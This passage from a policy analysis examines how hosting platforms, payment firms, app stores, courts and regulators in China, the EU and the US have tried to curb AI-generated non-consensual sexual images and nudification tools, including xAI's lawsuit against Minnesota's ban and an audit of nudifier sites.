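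Hosting platforms' rules seem to make some difference. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, about 18 percent of the Civitai models depicted real people, compared with 4 percent on Hugging Face. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, whereas Civitai restricted the example pictures more than the models. The comparison makes Hugging Face look somewhat better than it should, because the Civitai sample contained only add-ons, the usual format for models of real people.

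Civitai got better results where it actively policed uploads. It said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no Civitai model designed to produce photorealistic pictures of minors.

In May 2025 Civitai removed all models of real people. A year later, all seven hubs with published rules in Wang and colleagues' study prohibited or restricted such models. The team found 935 likeness entries across eight hubs, far fewer than the 34,439 variants once on Civitai alone. The two teams searched in different ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the removal, but a drop is what we would expect if the removal worked.

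However, copies remain available through the eighth hub, an archive that lists models from other sites and publishes no content rules. In the study, 997 of its entries were still available there after disappearing from Civitai. The archive's busiest day was 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its safety rules. That day's activity looks more like bulk copying by people who wanted to preserve the models than the migration Wang and colleagues describe, because makers kept uploading to Civitai at almost the same rate (451 new entries in April and 446 in May).

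The archive is vulnerable because it relies on other companies for storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files behind its listings to Hugging Face, where only 424 accounts had uploaded them. Four fifths of the folders had no description or an empty one, so users would have had little reason to report them. Instead of relying on user reports, hubs could share hashes of the files they ban. Changing a file slightly would defeat an exact match, but the people who uploaded thousands of files in bulk probably wouldn't have bothered.

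### Payments, app stores and prosecution

Card companies have more influence over the sites that host models than over the hobbyists who make them. Civitai's "Celebrity" models had earned about $1,500 in tips in total, or roughly four cents each, so money was evidently not their makers' motive. Civitai itself needed to take card payments, and it removed likeness models while payment companies were pressuring it about its content.

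Some of this activity is more commercial. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 requests from a feature through which Civitai users offered rewards for models or pictures they wanted. Between October 2023 and January 2025, 323 of the requests were for models or pictures of real people. Wang and colleagues found one network of 668 models whose operators displayed 914 completed commissions, mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters. Payment firms can cut off sellers like these, but they can do less about the most determined, such as a seller of abuse videos, quoted by IWF, who accepted only cryptocurrency.

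App stores can withdraw an app built on an open model, and regulators have begun asking them about nudification apps. But app stores cannot control websites or a model already on a laptop.

Criminal law applies to the user wherever the model runs. In February 2025, Europol supported an operation in 19 countries against a group that distributed fully AI-generated CSAM. The operation led to 25 arrests and identified 273 suspects, but investigators struggled because some countries had no law against such images. In the United States, a federal district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated CSAM, though not its production.

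Prosecution usually begins after somebody has shared a picture. If the student shows it to his friends, the police can search his laptop and may find the model and the picture there, which would give them much of the evidence that a provider's log would have held. If he shows nobody, he will probably never be caught, and the classmate will never know.

### Displacement or convenience?

One objection to strict duties on hosted services is that they push abusers towards tools that nobody can monitor. The forums that ban Grok and the archived copies of banned models both support this objection. On this view, providers end up checking and logging millions of harmless users after the people they wanted to catch have left.

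But most abusers, unlike the members of those forums, use whatever tool is easiest to reach. Grok's users made millions of sexualised pictures when they only had to reply to a post. In South Korea, more than 80 percent of those arrested over a wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024 were teenagers, according to the IWF. The requests on Civitai also support this, because people don't usually offer a reward for something they can easily make themselves.

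Both accounts are probably right about the people they describe, but they disagree about how many people fit each description. A rise in reports doesn't settle which group is larger. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, British children who believed that someone had faked a sexual image of them made 420 reports in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025. The figures don't show which tools people used, or even whether every image involved AI.

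Whether a policy appears to work also depends on whether researchers count pictures, abusers or victims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hosted service blocks 1,000 people who would each have made one abusive picture. If 950 give up and 50 install a model at home and make 30 pictures each, the number of pictures rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Researchers who counted only pictures would conclude that the policy had failed, even though 95 percent of the abusers had stopped and the number of victims had probably fallen sharply.

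Better data would record which tool was used to make the images. Police who seize a device can usually see whether it has an image model on it, so a random sample of closed cases, with schoolchildren separated from organised offenders, would show how each group made its pictures. Metadata is less reliable because, although the IWF can sometimes read a model's name from an image file, offenders often strip it out.

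Researchers would also need to study what happens when an easy tool disappears. The EU's ban lets them compare member states with countries that changed nothing, provided somebody collected baseline data before 2 December 2026. The useful measures are new victims, visits to nudification sites and downloads of open models. If the number of victims falls and downloads stay flat, most abusers depended on easy tools. If the number of victims soon recovers and police find more models on the devices they seize, abusers have switched to running models on their own devices, where no provider can see the abuse.

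## Can regulators enforce the duties?

So far, enforcement has depended more on whether regulators could find the company than on which duty it breached. Google, ByteDance and xAI have offices, staff and revenue to lose, so when a regulator objects they usually change the product or go to court. The people behind many nudification sites hide their names and can move to a new web address, and most of the biggest sites stayed open when the EU banned them.

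### China's campaign against AI misuse

China has acted against far more products than the EU or any US state. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration started a national campaign against the misuse of AI and opened a special channel for complaints from the public. It reported on the first phase in July and published results for the second in September.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
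| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak filters, missing labels, planted training data | False information, vulgar or violent content, impersonation, harm to minors |
| Products | More than 14,000 AI products | More than 2,400 sites and apps |
| Accounts | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Items of content removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Open datasets removed | 9 | Not given |

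The second phase removed fewer items than the first, so each phase's totals evidently cover that phase alone. A similar campaign in 2025 dealt with about 3,500 AI products in its first phase. The fourfold increase may reflect stricter enforcement or just many more AI products to inspect.

These counts show that the regulator can act on a very large scale within months, but they are much weaker evidence that people are safer. "Dealt with" can mean anything from a warning to a closure. The first total includes AI agents, so one developer with five hundred nearly identical chat characters could presumably account for five hundred products. The regulator doesn't say how many products came back under another name, how many decisions were mistakes or how many victims got help.

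The second announcement also describes seven groups of example cases, with the names partly masked. In one group, people swapped faces and voices to show public figures dancing suggestively or kissing, and made money from the results. These cases come closest to punishing a lack of consent, and the penalty applied to the accounts that published the material. In another group, chat characters produced pornographic content. None of the examples involves a provider that skipped an identity check or failed to prompt its users for consent.

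China's list of cases includes none about identity checks, the duty that most distinguishes its approach. Almost every provider may check identities, since logging in with a phone number is easy and normal in China, or inspectors may rarely look for violations.

The announcement gives no amounts for fines, and the fines in China's AI rules are small. In the 2024 voice case, the Beijing Internet Court awarded the voice artist 250,000 yuan, more than the maximum fine under the companion chatbot measures. The general law on personal information allows much larger fines, up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover, for serious breaches, which could include processing people's faces without a legal basis.

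China's filing rules give its regulators more leverage. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details with the regulator. If it hasn't filed, officials can act against the app without proving that it harmed anybody. Huawei's app store now checks generative AI apps for their filing and labels. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also retest samples of the apps in their stores. Google Play doesn't operate in mainland China, so an app that these stores reject loses much of its market.

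Filing works well against companies that want to reach ordinary phone users. It also lets the state block a service for political reasons, and it is a relatively heavier burden for a small developer than for ByteDance.

The campaign has also led Douyin, Weibo and other platforms to expand their libraries of faces and voiceprints so that their software can spot imitations. The announcement doesn't say whose faces these libraries contain, or whether those people consented.

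### The first days of the EU ban

On 2 December 2026, the day the nudification ban took effect, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk that their services contribute to gender-based violence, and what they were doing to keep people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

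The Commission made these requests under the Digital Services Act. A request is a first step and doesn't mean Google or Apple has broken the law. But the Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, so both companies have good reason to take the requests seriously.

But many nudification services are websites, which people can reach without an app store. An audit by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz, published in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), found that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, and more than 38 million worldwide.

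The two researchers also gave each of the ten sites a realistic AI-generated photo of a woman. No site refused it because of its content. Eight began to undress her without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up warning where users confirmed they had consent. Shultz told WIRED that the ban was "functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026).

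The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the photo does not exist. A site could claim that it would have refused a photo of a real woman. That is hard to believe of a site that asks only one question, which any user can answer with a click, but a regulator needs better evidence to impose a fine.

Mantzarlis therefore suggests that regulators should either be able to see how the sites process uploads or have legal protection to test them with photos that real people have donated. A site might argue that a donor's picture was consensual because she had agreed to the test. The regulator could reply that the site never contacted her and did not know whether she agreed.

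Only one of the ten sites seemed to have gone offline, and it was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This fits the idea that businesses within reach of an EU regulator behave differently from those that aren't, but one site is very little evidence, and it may have closed for another reason.

It is too early to call the ban a failure, but not all of the authorities were ready, even though they knew the date months in advance.

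National market surveillance authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share responsibility for enforcing the ban. The national authorities can demand a provider's documents, datasets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Every member state had to name at least one such authority by 2 August 2025. In April 2026, the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a national contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those eight still needed final approval.

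That number is now out of date. Germany's network regulator took over the role in the summer, and Koever reports that it received more than forty new posts for its AI work. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, opened an AI Office at about the same time. The list also counts contact points, so a country missing from it may already have had an authority. But Austria had still not named an authority when the ban began, according to *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Die Grünen, a party that wants faster enforcement.

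If the classmate lived in Vienna, she would therefore have had no national authority to complain to under the AI Act. She could still go to court herself to enforce the ban, which the Commission says individuals may do, but she would first have to find someone to sue.

### xAI against Minnesota

xAI is easy to find, and it has fought back. On 27 July 2026 it asked a federal court to strike down Minnesota's nudification ban, which was due to take effect five days later.

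xAI argues that Minnesota's law restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much of it. MTSU's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology* describes two of the company's objections: the ban applies even if the person shown agreed to the picture or made it, and its definition of "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public. Minnesota took that definition from its criminal code, which includes the inner thigh. Read literally, the ban would cover a tool that edits a picture of a man in a suit to show him in running shorts.

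In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that xAI was challenging the whole law before anyone had enforced it. xAI therefore had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweighed its constitutional ones. According to the state, xAI conceded that Minnesota has a compelling interest in blocking AI-generated sexual images. The memorandum adds that the free-speech interest belongs to xAI's users, and that xAI itself stood to lose only a small amount of money, since it could adjust its product.

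The memorandum also describes how three women told legislators that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them and dozens of other women. One of the three had used up her savings trying to recover and warn the others. Another was six months pregnant when she found out, and stopped going to work because she didn't know who had seen the pictures.

The state won its first victories because xAI waited almost three months to sue. Opponents of another Minnesota law, a ban on prediction markets with the same starting date, had sued early enough for a judge to hear them before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have protected the company while the case continued.

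Frank wrote that xAI would have acted more quickly if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm". The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". But MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional questions complex, and according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on them.

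xAI appealed on the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region granted the injunction that Frank had refused, putting the law on hold during the appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). So neither court has explained whether the Constitution allows a ban like this.

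The order may also protect only xAI, which had asked the district court to stop the state from enforcing the law against the company. If the appeals court granted only that, Minnesota could still enforce the law against dedicated nudification sites. Because the defendant is the attorney general, victims might also still be able to bring their own claims.

A court blocked much of California's law on election deepfakes, but a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a better chance in court because California's law restricted political speech. This seems right, but the lack of an exception for consent is probably the weakest part of Minnesota's case. The legislature could add one, though the law would then be harder for providers to apply.

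The threat of penalties may have influenced xAI before any court imposed one. The company told Frank it would suspend features for users in Minnesota. It also told the appeals court that its image tool, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections" against such pictures, and it has begun suing users it accuses of getting around them. Those suits suggest the company can trace at least some of its users.

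xAI may be more worried about private claims than about the state. Families in Arkansas, a group of five children and a British member of Parliament have all sued over sexual images made with Grok. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, according to Minnesota's memorandum.

### Lawsuits and fines that have had results

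Eight attorneys general, and then Oregon, sued OpenAI this autumn. The suits are only weeks old, so it is not yet clear whether the states can prove their allegations. California's attorney general moved faster against xAI, sending it a letter in January 2026 that demanded it stop producing non-consensual sexual images. xAI had announced its technical blocks two days earlier, so it is hard to credit the letter with any change.

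San Francisco's city attorney achieved one of the clearest results against nudification sites, using ordinary laws on unfair business practices to disrupt more than half of the sites targeted. In August 2024 the office sued the owners of sixteen sites, which together had received about 200 million visits in six months. By the following summer, ten had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. The other sites remained, and a site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else.

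Regulators have also fined companies for poor age checks. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, fined the operator of the nudification site Undress.cc £50,000 in November 2025 because the site didn't have proper age checks. Earlier that year, Italy's data protection authority fined the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly for lacking an effective age check.

The largest payments over missing consent come from cases that did not involve generated images. Texas accused Meta of scanning the faces in people's photos without their agreement, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. In 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas almost as much to settle several privacy claims, including one about face and voice data. These settlements show that a state can make it expensive to ignore consent, at least when the company is rich and can be located. But the case against Meta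 took more than two years, which is too long for a teenager whose picture is circulating at her school.

### What a fine costs a small site

How much a fine matters depends on the company that has to pay it. Suppose an app with annual turnover of €1 million and a technology company with annual turnover of €10 billion each commit a serious breach. The table's figures for Minnesota are based on one hundred prohibited uses at $500,000 each and apply only if the law survives in court.

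| Rule | Small app | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Up to €70,000 | Up to €700 million |
| China's companion chatbot measures | Up to 200,000 yuan | Up to 200,000 yuan |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Up to $50 million | Up to $50 million |

Only the EU's maximum penalty rises with turnover. Minnesota's is many times what would bankrupt the small app, but a company with €10 billion could pay it unless it had allowed thousands of images.

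An operator who expects never to pay can ignore all three. If he thinks he has a 1 percent chance of having to pay the EU's maximum of €70,000, his expected cost is only €700, less than a busy site might earn in a day. Raising the maximum tenfold would bring the expected cost to €7,000. Finding ten times as many operators would have the same effect and would also close their sites.

### Vague rules and scarce staff

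Nobody has yet settled how many failures are too many under the EU's standard of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and a company like xAI can use that uncertainty. Regulators could make disputes over this standard much more concrete by publishing a test, such as a fixed set of requests that a tool must refuse at a stated rate.

Vagueness is a much weaker excuse for the sites that Mantzarlis tested, because no one could reasonably read a user's ticked box as the depicted person's explicit consent.

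Regulators are also short of staff. The European unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it also has to examine the most advanced models. The German regulator's roughly forty new posts must also cover its other duties under the AI Act. More staff would help regulators deal with large companies, which have complicated systems and lawyers who send long replies to regulators' letters.

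But a shortage of staff doesn't explain why the big nudification sites were still open, since two researchers without any official powers identified ten of them, tested them all and published the results on the first day. It is harder to deliver an order to an owner who may be using a shell company on another continent. In October 2025, for instance, Italy's data protection authority ordered the nudification app ClothOff, run by a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italians' data.

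### The companies around a hidden site

A hidden operator still needs other businesses. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on mainstream companies such as Google and Cloudflare, which helps keep websites fast and online. Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one site. At least two sites sent users' photos to a model labelled Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and whoever runs that model for them could stop doing so.

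Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to have a legal duty to check whom they serve. They suggest the British "failure to prevent" approach, under which a company is liable for certain wrongs connected with its business unless it took reasonable steps to prevent them. A payment company would have to explain why it had processed subscriptions to a site that advertises undressing people.

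They also want search engines to remove every result for a web domain once the authorities have seized it. Their audit found such results for 26 members of the European Parliament. The results no longer lead to a working page, but they can still connect a politician's name with pornography.

A host that faces a large fine for one illegal site may also drop lawful sites that look similar, such as an adult service that checks consent or a forum where victims discuss what happened to them. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by limiting a host's duty to sites that a court or regulator has already named, and by giving site owners a quick appeal. The authorities would then have to keep adding new addresses to the list as operators moved their sites, but they wouldn't need to know who the operators were.
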